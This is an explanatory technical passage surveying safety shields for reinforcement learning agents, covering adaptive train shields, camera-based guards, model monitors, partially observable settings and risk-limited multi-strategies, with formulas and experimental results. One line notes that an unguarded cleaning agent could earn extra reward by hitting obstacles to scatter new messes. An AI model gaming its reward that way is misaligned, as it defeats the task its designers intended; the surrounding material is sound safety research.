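With a memory of 13 steps and 3 action cells, the shield ran out of actions in 288 of 500 test episodes. With 5 action cells this happened in 6 episodes, and with 30 it never happened. It also never happened in testing with a memory of 100 steps and 30 action cells, but the realizability check showed that it could, because 100 steps are enough to block all 30 cells. A memory of 13 steps can block at most 13. When the check fails, a method from *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) can produce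 a simple explanation.

With realizable settings, the shield gave the following results over 500 runs per policy, shown as the share of runs that reached the target and the share that ended in a collision:

| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | With the repetition rule | With the closest safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 87% / 3% | 87% / 0% | 90% / 0% | 92% / 0% |
| Partly trained | 85% / 4% | 85% / 0% | 87% / 0% | 87% / 0% |
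| Fully trained, but without laser data | 22% / 78% | 40% / 0% | 47% / 1% | 69% / 1% |

The shield helped most when the policy was worst. The remaining collisions happened because the robot cannot see everything around it, and Kim and colleagues say that more beams would prevent them. The realizability check proves that the rules always leave the robot an action, but it cannot prove that 23 beams detect every obstacle. Kim and colleagues added the shield to policies that were already trained, so these robot results do not cover exploration. In a second test, four simulated agents had to cross paths at a safe distance and knew each other's exact positions. Without a shield, 34% to 47% of the runs ended in a collision, and with one, none did.

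### Grids compared with formulas

The choice between a grid and symbolic guards like CESAR's depends mainly on the system:

| | Grid with simulations | Symbolic guards |
|---|---|---|
| Required model | Any simulator | Equations that the prover can handle |
| Number of dimensions | Cells multiply with each variable | Formulas may grow doubly exponentially |
| Evidence of safety | Statistics for the tested agent | Proof for every policy |
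| Unbounded spaces | Need an artificial limit | No limit needed |
| Changed constants | New computation | Same formula with new values |

As in other finite games, each additional variable multiplies the number of cells. The number of simulations grows faster, because taking three values per dimension gives 9 starting states per cell with two variables and 81 with four. Designers can sometimes leave variables out. The cart with the pole has four variables, but the pole's balance depends only on its angle and rate of rotation, so a grid over these two is enough.

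The 41-hour computation for the ball shows that proof is possible for grids. But such a proof requires a program that can enclose all reachable states tightly enough, and the ball is an easy case because its equations of motion are linear.

When the state space is unbounded, the designer must decide whether states beyond the grid count as safe, a choice that formulas don't require. The ball's speed has no limit in the model, because repeated hits can keep making it faster. *Uppaal Coshy* therefore treats everything beyond the grid as one extra cell, from which the ball never returns. If the designer declares this cell unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already very fast. If the designer declares it safe, the shield allows those hits, but the computation doesn't cover what happens to the ball afterward.

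## Guards that loosen as the agent measures its surroundings

A guard written as a formula keeps quantities such as the braking rate as symbols, so a shield can evaluate it again whenever it has better values. Feng and colleagues use this to build adaptive shields. The designer only needs to know bounds on the system's unknown properties, which appear in the guard's formula. The bounds start out loose, which makes the guard strict. As the agent measures its surroundings, the shield tightens the bounds and allows more actions.

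A fixed guard would have to cover the worst case forever, like the guard for wet rails that blocks harmless actions on dry ones.

### A train on an unknown slope

In the main example, a train must stop before position e on a track of unknown slope. As before, it brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A, and it decides again within T seconds. Gravity adds an acceleration f(x), which is positive where the track runs downhill, so the speed changes at the rate v′ = a + f(x). The designer does not know the function f but supplies two constants that limit it:

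- F is the largest value that f can have anywhere. It must be smaller than B, or the brakes might not stop the train.
- k is the most that f can change per meter of track.

The model also assumes that the train can always climb when it accelerates.

A fixed shield can use only F. The train slows at a rate of at least B − F, so it can stop in time if x + v²/(2(B − F)) ≤ e.

Suppose the shield also has a bound y on the slope's effect at the train's current position, so that f(x) ≤ y. Feng and colleagues derive a better condition in two steps. By the cautious estimate, the train stops within D = v²/(2(B − F)) meters. Over that distance f can rise by at most kD, so it never exceeds s, the smaller of F and y + kD. The train therefore slows at a rate of at least B − s, and the invariant becomes

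x + v²/(2(B − s)) ≤ e.

The guard allows the agent to accelerate only if the invariant would still hold after T seconds of acceleration at the highest possible rate, A + F.

In one of the case studies, A and B are 4 meters per second squared, F is 3, k is 0.0025 and T is one second. For a train moving at 30 meters per second, these numbers give the following distances:

| What the shield knows | Distance needed to stop | Distance required for accelerating |
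|---|---|---|
| Only that f is at most 3 | 450 m | 718 m |
| Also that f is at most 0.4 here | 182 m | 413 m |
| That the whole track is level | 112.5 m | 176.5 m |

With 500 meters left, the fixed shield forces the train to brake, but the adaptive shield still lets it accelerate. The adaptive shield remains conservative because the track might get steeper ahead. Repeating the argument with 182 meters in place of 450 would reduce the stopping distance to 143 meters, but the invariant applies it only once.

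### Why the invariant may only grow

A bound on the slope at one position may not hold once the train moves. The shield therefore raises the bound y by k for every meter traveled, written in the plant as y′ = kv. Before each decision, it replaces y with a newly measured bound if that bound is lower.

The invariant holds during braking even though y keeps growing. The cautious stopping distance D shrinks by at least one meter for every meter traveled, so the sum y + kD, which limits the slope's effect on the rest of the journey, never rises. This is the central step in the proof that braking is always safe.

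New knowledge must also leave the train inside the invariant. Feng and colleagues therefore add a fourth condition to the three from the beginning, which is that tightening a bound may add states to the invariant but never remove any. If it could remove states, a train in a safe state could take a measurement and end up outside the invariant, although nothing about the train or the track had changed. The induction would then fail, because it requires every step to start inside the invariant, and the shield might have no fallback action that is proved safe. The train's invariant meets this condition because a smaller y means a shorter stopping distance.

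### From noisy measurements to a bound

Suppose a sensor at position xᵢ returns ωᵢ = f(xᵢ) − ηᵢ, where the noise ηᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Since f changes by at most k per meter,

f(x) ≤ ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ.

This always holds, but the shield does not know ηᵢ. It can, however, choose a small failure probability ε and look up the number z that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. For ε = 10⁻⁷, z is about 5.2. The bound from one measurement is then

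ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ| + σz.

It can be wrong only if ηᵢ is greater than σz, so it fails with probability at most ε.

If the sensor is noisy, this margin may be too large to be useful. The shield can then average several measurements with weights λᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1. The inequality above holds for each measurement, so it also holds for their weighted average. If the noise values are independent, their weighted average is again normal, with standard deviation σ√(Σλᵢ²). The bound becomes

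Σλᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + σz√(Σλᵢ²).

It too fails with probability at most ε, however many measurements it combines. With n equal weights, the noise margin shrinks to σz/√n.

More measurements are not always better, because older ones come from farther away. Suppose that σ is 0.1, that the train measures once per second at 30 meters per second, and that the track is level and the readings average zero:

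| Latest measurements averaged | Margin for distance | Margin for noise | Bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Four measurements are best here. On a smoother track or with a noisier sensor, the best number would be higher.

### The safety budget

Each new average may be wrong, and the risks add up, so the designer sets a safety budget, a limit on the total probability of failure that is typically about one in a million. Each average has its own ε, a limit on the probability of an error, which the shield subtracts from the budget. If too little is left for a new average, the shield doesn't calculate it and keeps its old bounds. The probability that any bound is ever wrong is at most the sum of the ε's, so it never exceeds the budget.

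A train that has used up its budget stays as safe as before. On a fixed track it can even keep using what it has learned, because adding k for every meter between two positions turns a bound for one into a bound for the other without using any of the budget.

Feng and colleagues use an inference policy to decide when to calculate a new average, how to weight the measurements and how much of the budget to use. The agent can learn this policy along with its policy for driving. As with a nondeterministic controller, the designer proves that every option is sound, and the agent looks for the most useful one. But the inference policy has to obey two restrictions.

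First, the agent may not choose measurements by their values. Suppose a stationary train takes 1,000 measurements, each giving a bound that fails with probability 10⁻⁷. If the agent used only the lowest reading, the bound would be wrong whenever any of the 1,000 noise values was greater than 5.2σ. This would happen with probability about 10⁻⁴, a thousand times what the shield subtracts from the budget. Running many scientific tests and reporting only the most favorable one is the same mistake. The shield therefore hides the readings from the agent, which learns only where and when measurements are available.

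Second, the shield may not reuse a measurement in a later decision, because the agent could then indirectly select measurements by their value. If a reading is low by chance, the bound drops and the train may accelerate, so its speed then depends on the reading. A policy of reusing the last measurement whenever the train is fast would therefore favor low readings, even if the agent had no access to their values. Reuse within a single decision is harmless because the train has not yet reacted.

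The second restriction makes averaging less attractive than it appears in the table. A train that averages four measurements at a time has to wait four seconds for the next four, while its bound rises by 0.075 per second, from 0.37 to 0.67. Using each measurement alone would bring the bound back to 0.52 every second but consume four times as much of the budget.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers any agent, trained or untrained, and runs of any length. If the system starts inside the invariant with correct bounds and a budget of ε, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof extends the induction for ordinary shields. At each step, either the bounds are correct and the system stays inside the invariant, or a new bound is wrong, and the probability of that is at most the amount the shield subtracts from the budget for that bound.

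The theorem requires a proof of every condition in the specification and an environment that matches the specification. As with other shields, the model of the plant must be accurate, but here the measurement noise must also be exactly what the designer declared.

If an agent trains on a single track, one budget covers all of training and everything afterward. But agents often train on many tracks so that they can adapt to new ones. The shield then has to restart each episode with loose bounds and a new budget, and the theorem applies to each episode separately. The risk over all of training is at most the budget times the number of episodes. In the aircraft case study below, the budget is 10⁻⁷ per encounter and training consists of 10,000 encounters, so the probability of any crash during training is at most 0.001.

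The same multiplication applies after training, so after ten million encounters the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything. With normally distributed noise, a budget a thousand times smaller raises z from 5.2 to 6.4, which makes the noise margins only about 22% larger.

### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested adaptive shields in four simulated settings:

- **Sisyphean Train:** A train repeatedly climbs the same hill and has to stop within the last 100 meters before a station. Its total budget is 0.001.
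- **Versatile Train:** The train has the same task on a different random track in each episode, and it learns its own inference policy.
- **Crossing the River:** A robot has to cross a river at night by a bridge whose position it does not know. Its lamp lets it locate the bridge from up to five meters away but uses energy.
- **Revisiting ACAS X:** An aircraft has to pass an approaching intruder at a sufficient vertical distance while straying as little as possible from its planned altitude.

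The last three have a budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode. In each setting, one agent had no shield, one had a fixed shield and one had an adaptive shield. All three received the measured bounds as inputs, but only the adaptive shield used them in its guards, so the comparison does not simply reward the agent with the most information. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| Case study | Return, no shield | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield |
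|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisyphean Train | 8.3 | 110.7 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Versatile Train, precise sensor | 10.0 | 102.7 | 0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Versatile Train, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 94.3 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Crossing the River | 3.9 | 325.7 | 0.7 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Revisiting ACAS X | 6.7 | 987.0 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The crashes are those of the unshielded agents. No agent with a shield of either kind ever crashed.

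The unshielded aircraft crashed in about one in ten encounters, both during training and in the roughly 250 test encounters afterward. With the adaptive shield, it earned almost the same return without any crashes. Each run had 10,000 encounters, far too few to measure a probability of one in ten million, so we have to rely on the proof for the guarantee itself.

In the train environments, the agent recovered with the adaptive shield between half and nine tenths of the return it lost with the fixed shield. These gains depend on how loose the designer's initial bounds are. Feng and colleagues describe F as very conservative for the Sisyphean Train, so the agent has a lot to gain from measuring there.

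The river is the extreme case, because a robot with a fixed shield can never be sure enough of the bridge's position to cross. Its return of −5.0 equals the penalty for waiting through all 50 steps with the lamp off. The robot with the adaptive shield learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and move along the bank until it found the bridge. It learned to gather this information without a separate reward for doing so, because the shield would otherwise have blocked it from crossing.

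In the aircraft case, the agent does not know whether the intruder follows the rules of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. A compliant intruder never accelerates toward the agent's altitude, so a small maneuver is enough. Otherwise, the shield must treat the intruder as an adversary. Two independent reports, from a radio call and from the intruder's trajectory, each wrongly identify an intruder as compliant with probability 10⁻⁴. The error probability of one report exceeds the allowed 10⁻⁷, but the probability that both are wrong is only 10⁻⁸. Each report also misses a compliant intruder 10% of the time, so the shield can recognize at most about 81% of them.

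### Learning how to spend the budget

The two versions of the Versatile Train show why learning the inference policy can help. In the first, the slope changes quickly and σ is 0.001. A single measurement is accurate to about 0.005, but its error bound grows by 0.06 over the next 30 meters, so the train should use each measurement immediately. In the second, the slope hardly changes and σ is 1. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the margin for a single measurement is 5.2, which is useless because the designer already knows that f is at most 2.5. Averaging 20 measurements reduces the margin to about 1.2.

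| Inference policy | Return, precise sensor | Return, noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Use measurements at every step | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Use measurements every 20 steps | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Learned | 9.1 | 9.1 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the learned policy is at least competitive with the best fixed rule in both settings. On average, it did slightly worse than the best rule with the precise sensor and slightly better with the noisy one. Its main advantage is that the designer does not have to know in advance which rule suits the track.

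The size of the budget often matters little. On the Sisyphean Train, budgets from 10⁻⁸ to 1 all gave returns of about 7. The aircraft's return rose from 6.0 with a budget of 10⁻⁹ to 10.1 with a budget of 0.1. The smaller budget is too small to accept even two reports of compliance. The aircraft did not crash in any of these runs, although a budget of 0.1 would permit about 1,000 crashes in 10,000 encounters. A wrong bound leads to a crash only if the agent is also close to the limit. But with a budget of 0.1 per episode, the Versatile Train with the noisy sensor crashed 124 times during training, more often than without a shield.

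The shields increased training time by 2.5% to 14.3%, or at most 2.4 milliseconds per step, even though the software was unoptimized Python. Most of the added time went into calculating the bounds.

### What the designer must still supply

An adaptive shield needs a more detailed specification than a fixed one. Besides the plant, the guards and the invariant, the designer must provide limits such as F and k, the noise distribution, and a formula for turning measurements into bounds. The software then generates the conditions to prove. These conditions don't involve probabilities, because the general theorem covers them.

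The case studies required 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or needed only a trivial hint. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced KeYmaera X user can complete each of the other five in under an hour, not counting the time needed to find the invariant.

A simpler example in the same paper, separate from its case studies, shows why the proofs matter. When the agent commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The guard uses the upper bound on θ to calculate the train's movement over the next T seconds. This is correct when the train speeds up but wrong when it brakes, because the worst case is then the lower bound.

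Suppose B is 2, θ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and φ is zero. A train moving at 20 meters per second with 150 meters left chooses u = −1. The guard computes a required distance of 147 meters and accepts the action. If θ is really 0.7, a second later the train has 130 meters left but needs 133 to stop. KeYmaera X could not prove this guard safe, because the guard does not preserve the invariant.

No prover can check whether the noise model is right, yet the shield's margin depends heavily on it. In the Sisyphean Train, the noise is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3, and the shield averages 20 measurements at a time. Early in training, the error budget allows each average a failure probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of the noise, then gives a margin of about 77 meters per second squared, and an agent that used it did no better than one with a fixed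 shield. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the noise's bounds, gives a margin of 0.37. Even this is larger than necessary, since the noise can never exceed 0.3.

Stronger assumptions give tighter bounds but are harder to verify. If the noise is assumed to be normally distributed, the guarantee depends on errors of more than five standard deviations being as rare as the formula predicts. An engineer would need tens of millions of measurements to check this. A constant error is worse, because averaging does not remove it. Suppose σ is 0.1 but the sensor always reads 0.3 too low. An average of 100 measurements at one spot has a margin of only 0.05, so the bound is almost certainly wrong, although the shield's calculation allows only a 10⁻⁷ probability of that.

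Feng and colleagues argue that their assumptions are still easier to check than those of a common alternative, which models the unknown function as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. In that approach, the smoothness assumptions are implicit in the choice of distribution and nearly impossible to test, whereas an engineer can survey a track to find out how quickly its slope changes.

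Other adaptive shields require less from the designer but give weaker guarantees. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses a model trained on earlier data to infer a system's hidden properties. Its shield reduced violations in simulation, but its theory bounds the average rate of violations, not the probability that one ever occurs. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) loosen their shields as they learn unknown transition probabilities. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specification* (2025), the safety requirement itself changes while the agent runs, and the shield takes up to a few seconds per step to adapt.

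A shield can also adapt by becoming stricter. In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu, Gosain and colleagues, 2025), the shield starts from an approximate model and tightens where the robot's real behavior departs from it. In tests, a physical Turtlebot 2 robot learned safely with little human intervention.

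## Camera images and faulty models: when the guard's inputs are wrong

The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues estimate a track's slope from noisy measurements, but they still rely on exact readings of the train's position and speed. Many agents have no such readings. A robot with a camera receives pixels, but its guards need the distance to an obstacle. Even with perfect readings, a guard can be wrong because its formula comes from a plant model that may be faulty.

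### An agent that sees only pixels

In 2020, Hunt and colleagues combined verified guards with an agent that learns from images. Until then, provably safe methods had mostly read positions from the simulator's internal state. The new system works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts learning, the designer trains an object detector, a neural network that finds the centers of objects in an image. The training images consist of one picture of each safety-relevant object, pasted at random places onto one background.
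2. At each step, the agent chooses an action from the raw image.
3. The detector extracts the positions of the safety-relevant objects, and a controller monitor derived from a dL proof checks the action against them.
4. If the monitor rejects the action, the shield substitutes a random allowed one.

Only the guards use the detected positions. The agent sees the whole image, so it can learn about objects that the detector ignores. In a test game called XO, the agent collects X's and avoids O's. The detector finds only the agent and the O's, so the designer has to describe the hazards but not the task.

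The baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and the shielded agent used the same algorithm with guards. The figures are medians of at least four training runs:

| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, with guards | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, with guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal past obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
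| Cleaning up messes | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle scatters new messes, and the agent earns a reward for each one it picks up. An agent without guards can therefore earn extra reward by hitting obstacles. Neither the guarded nor the unguarded agent learned this task or the goal task well, so their similar rewards on these tasks are weak evidence of how much the guards reduce reward.

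The zeros are also weak evidence about real cameras, because the environments are simple drawings with objects of constant size and the detector was trained on pictures of those same objects.

### Which errors the proof covers

The safety theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The detector places every safety-relevant object within a distance ε of its true position.
- The initial state is safe, and every state that the agent reaches through allowed actions has at least one allowed action.
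- The models of the plant and the controller include every change in the detected positions that can occur.

The proof applies the usual induction to the detected positions and shows that they are always safe. A margin in the guard extends this to the true positions. In the paper's example, a vehicle approaches an obstacle, and the detected position of each may be wrong by up to ε/2, so the detected distance may be wrong by up to ε. The guard adds ε to the distance it requires. The proof then shows that the detected distance stays above ε, so the true distance stays above zero.

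The assumption about changes in detected positions is demanding, although Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable". In one example, the train has A = 1, B = 2 and a decision every second. It moves at 20 meters per second toward an obstacle 135 meters away, and the detected distance may be wrong by up to 4 meters. If the detector is exactly right, 131 meters remain after subtracting the margin. Accelerating requires 130.75 meters, so the guard allows it. A second later, the train is moving at 21 meters per second with 114.5 meters left, and it needs 110.25 meters to stop.

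If the detector now reads 4 meters too low, only 106.5 meters remain after subtracting the margin, and the guard rejects even full braking. The detected distance has shrunk by 24.5 meters in one second, but the equations allow only 20.5. The error never exceeded 4 meters, yet the theorem no longer applies, because the plant in the example does not model an error that changes from image to image.

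The solution is to prove safety for the true distance and to let the train brake whatever the detector reports. Whenever the guard allows acceleration, the true distance is at least the detected distance minus 4 meters, which is enough. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, write such errors into the hybrid program itself. If x is the true position and Δ the largest error, the program

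m := * ; ?(x − Δ ≤ m ≤ x + Δ)

assigns any measurement m within Δ of x. A dL proof covers every run of the program, so the error may then change in any way from one step to the next.

With this, the proof allows for a bounded error, but the bound is still an assumption. Hunt and colleagues' detector reports an object only where the network gives it a probability of at least 0.5. If the network gives a real obstacle 0.4, the guard receives no position for it, and no margin helps. The theorem assumes this never happens. The example also assumes that the vehicle's speed is known exactly.

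### Comparing the model with observed motion

The system of Hunt and colleagues never checks whether the plant model is true. Justified speculative control, the earlier method of Fulton and Platzer, does this with a model monitor. After the train has braked for t seconds, the monitor tests whether t is at most T and whether the new speed v⁺ and position x⁺ satisfy

v⁺ = v − Bt and x⁺ = x + vt − Bt²/2.

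Suppose wet rails reduce the braking rate from 2 to 1.5 meters per second squared. After braking for one second from 20 meters per second, the train should be moving at 18 meters per second and have covered 19 meters. It is actually moving at 18.5 meters per second and has covered 19.25 meters, so the monitor returns "false".

The method then lifts the guards, and the safety guarantee no longer holds. Fulton and Platzer argue that a model that has just been shown to be wrong is no reason to restrict the agent. The guards return as soon as a movement fits the model again, but this doesn't restore the guarantee, because the train may by then be outside the invariant, where the proof doesn't cover its actions.

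On wet rails, lifting the guards is a poor response because the model was too optimistic and accelerating makes matters worse. Mitsch and Platzer switch to a fallback controller instead. They explain that this works less well for a false model than for a forbidden action. A shield can replace a forbidden action before it reaches the motor, which keeps the system inside the invariant, but it can detect a movement that contradicts the model only after the movement has happened. Their recovery theorem for this case assumes that the fallback takes over from the last state that fitted the model, and that the system follows the model from then on.

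Fulton and Platzer tested false models in their cruise-control simulation by randomly reducing the distance between the cars by two units, with a probability of 5%. Of the 12,848 starting states, 3 to 7 led to crashes for policies trained with the monitors, and more than 10,500 did for policies trained without them. However, the monitored cars again fell far behind in most runs, which presumably left them enough room to avoid a crash when the distance suddenly shrank.

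In a variant, the agent earned a reward for returning to states that fit the model. When the probability of a shift was 50%, it crashed from 34 starting states instead of 41, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Keeping several candidate models

An agent with only one model has no alternative when that model fails. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) therefore start with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. At each step, the algorithm discards every model inconsistent with the last movement and allows only actions that are safe under all the remaining models.

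Suppose the designer doesn't know whether the train brakes at 1, 1.5 or 2 meters per second squared:

| Braking rate | Distance required for accelerating at 20 m/s | Speed after braking for one second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 241 m | 19 m/s |
| 1.5 | 167.5 m | 18.5 m/s |
| 2 | 130.75 m | 18 m/s |

At first, the guard must require 241 meters. If the train brakes for a second and its speed drops to 18.5, the algorithm discards the other two models and the guard becomes less strict. Accelerating would not have tested the brakes, so a second version of the algorithm favors actions that can rule out a model. This version eventually discards all false models with probability 1, provided that in every state, each false model has an action that would refute it and is safe under all remaining models.

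The safety theorem requires that one of the candidate models is accurate and that some action is always safe under all remaining models. The proof is that no movement ever contradicts the accurate model, so it stays on the list and its guards apply at every step.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on cruise control with an unknown factor that multiplied the commanded acceleration and changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the agent never crashed and earned more reward than justified speculative control, which had 204 crashes.

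Fulton and Platzer provide programs that change a model and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance or letting a stationary obstacle move in a circle, so the designer does not have to write every candidate by hand. But the list may lack the true model. If the train brakes at 1.4, the first second of braking rules out all three candidates. The published algorithm then allows every action, because it has no models left to check actions against. For a quantity like the braking rate, a range is safer than a list, and Feng and colleagues' shields narrow such a range statistically.

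Measurement errors cause the opposite problem, since an exact comparison would discard the true model over a reading of 18.51 instead of 18.5. Monitors therefore need tolerances, like those in Mitsch and Platzer's. If each speed reading may be off by up to 0.1, the measured change in speed may be off by up to 0.2, and one second of braking is still enough to tell the three candidate models apart. With errors of up to 0.2 per reading, the predictions overlap and the train has to brake for longer.

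### Guards over sets of possible states

Sometimes the agent's sensors cannot reveal the state at all, such as when a robot is behind a wall. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) compute guards for the set of all states the system might be in, which they call the belief support.

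After each action, the shield collects every state that the action could lead to from any state in this set, then keeps those that could have produced the new observation. The guard allows an action only if every observation that may follow gives a winning set, meaning one from which some policy is certain to avoid harm.

When a robot can't tell which of several states it is in, it needs one action that is safe in all of them. Suppose two junctions look alike, but only turning left is safe at one and only turning right is safe at the other. A robot that doesn't know which junction it is at has no action that is sure to be safe, even though each junction has a safe one. The guards must therefore keep the robot from reaching this situation, for example by making it look at a signpost first.

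The shield of Carr and colleagues depends only on which states the system could be in, not on how probable each one is. The designer therefore needs to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. If the rule is only to avoid certain states, the model can also include transitions that never occur, as the abstractions of Alshiekh and colleagues can.

The experiments tested the shield on six grid worlds with tasks such as reaching a goal without meeting a hidden robot. Shielded agents never broke the safety rule during training, while unshielded agents broke it in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 episodes. Giving an unshielded agent the set of possible states as an extra input did not make it safe, because the set describes what may have happened so far, not what an action will cause.

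### Perception errors with known rates

A neural network that reads camera images may occasionally mistake almost any state for another. The set of possible states then grows until no action is safe in all of them. Recent work therefore accepts a small probability of error.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes the network return a set of states instead of one. The set contains the true state with a probability the designer chooses, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is allowed in every state in the set.

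The 95% is an average over situations like those in the calibration data, but an agent under a shield may encounter a different mix of situations. The network could be right 99% of the time in the middle of a taxiway and 60% at its edge. An aircraft that drifts toward the edge would then have much less than 95% protection. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave a safety guarantee for the complete system to future work.

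In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) estimate the perception network's error rates separately for each state. From labeled images, they calculate an interval for the probability of each network output in each state. The shield then tracks the lowest and highest probability that the system is in each state.

In their example, the system is in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise in state 2. The network produces an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is at least

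0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and by the same calculation with the opposite limits it is at most 0.87. The shield allows an action if it is safe with at least a chosen probability β in the worst case. An action that is safe only in state 1 therefore passes with β = 0.5 but not with β = 0.6.

By the theorem, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, where γ is the lowest probability that a safe action keeps the system in the safe set. This holds if the intervals contain the true error rates, which they do with a probability λ that the designer chooses. The bound falls quickly as H grows. Even with γ = 1 and β = 0.95, it is only about 36% for 20 steps.

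Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on TaxiNet, a benchmark in which an aircraft steers along a center line by camera. Each run had 20 steps, and a run was "stuck" if the shield blocked every action. For each shield, the table uses the value of β with the fewest failures:

| What the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
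| All observations, with single estimates of the error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| All observations, with intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The method of Carr and colleagues found no winning set on this benchmark, so it blocked almost every run at the start. Using intervals instead of single estimates reduced failures, but a quarter of the runs still failed. The interval method was also too slow for the two largest of the four benchmarks, including one with 344 states.

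The intervals account for the limited number of labeled images, but not for conditions missing from those images. If the designer collected all the images in clear weather, the true error rates in fog may lie far outside the intervals, in which case the theorem provides no guarantee.

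## Guards when some risk cannot be avoided

If the brakes of the vehicle in front of the wall can slip any number of times in a row, a strict shield never lets it start. Suppose each attempt to brake fails with a probability of 1%. From speed 1 with ten free cells, a vehicle that keeps braking hits the wall only if the brakes fail eleven times in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻²². The shield still forbids entering this state, because its guards treat every possible outcome the same, however unlikely it is. If every action in every state carries some chance of harm, a strict shield allows no action.

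Designers can instead limit the total probability of harm during a run to, say, 5%. A policy then counts as safe if its probability of ever reaching a harmful state from the initial state is at most this limit. Guards for such a limit are harder to find, because whether a risky action keeps the total within the limit depends on the other risks the agent takes.

### Multi-strategies

Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, compute nondeterministic controllers, which they call multi-strategies, for models that combine chance with an opponent. A multi-strategy is sound if every strategy that keeps to its allowed actions meets the designer's requirement, whatever the opponent does. The requirement can limit a probability or an average quantity, such as the number of moves. In their example, a robot must reach its destination in at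 most five moves on average, while a second robot may get in its way. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east and then south takes 5. Both meet the limit, so a sound multi-strategy can allow either first move and fix only the second.

The designer measures permissiveness by assigning each action a penalty, which counts against a multi-strategy that forbids the action. Dräger and colleagues look for the sound multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for all cases is known. They solve it by mixed integer linear programming, a general optimization method in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The solver finds increasingly permissive solutions as it runs, so the user can stop it early.

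An example from Heck and colleagues shows why a limit on total risk makes permissiveness difficult. It can be pictured as a drone flight with three legs. On each of the first two legs, the drone can take a safe route or a shortcut with a 10% chance of crashing. On the third leg, it has no choice and faces a 10% chance of crashing.

| First leg | Second leg | Total probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
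| Safe route | Safe route | 10% |
| Shortcut | Safe route | 19% |
| Safe route | Shortcut | 19% |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 27.1% |

With a limit of 20%, the drone can take either shortcut but not both. A multi-strategy that fixes one set of actions for each state must therefore permanently forbid one of them, and neither choice is more permissive than the other. When no risk is tolerated, a designer can combine two safe controllers into a more permissive one. Here, combining the two multi-strategies would let the drone take both shortcuts and exceed the limit.

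A multi-strategy can also choose the set of allowed actions at random. If it offers each shortcut 57% of the time and otherwise allows only the safe route, the total risk stays just below 20%, even for a drone that takes every shortcut it is offered. Dräger and colleagues prove that randomized multi-strategies are strictly more powerful than deterministic ones.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

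Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed a simpler approach in 2018, now known as the δ-shield. It uses two numbers that standard software can compute from the model. V(s) is the minimum risk in state s, meaning the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from there. Q(s, a) is the risk if the agent takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows a if

δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s),

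where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the minimum risk.

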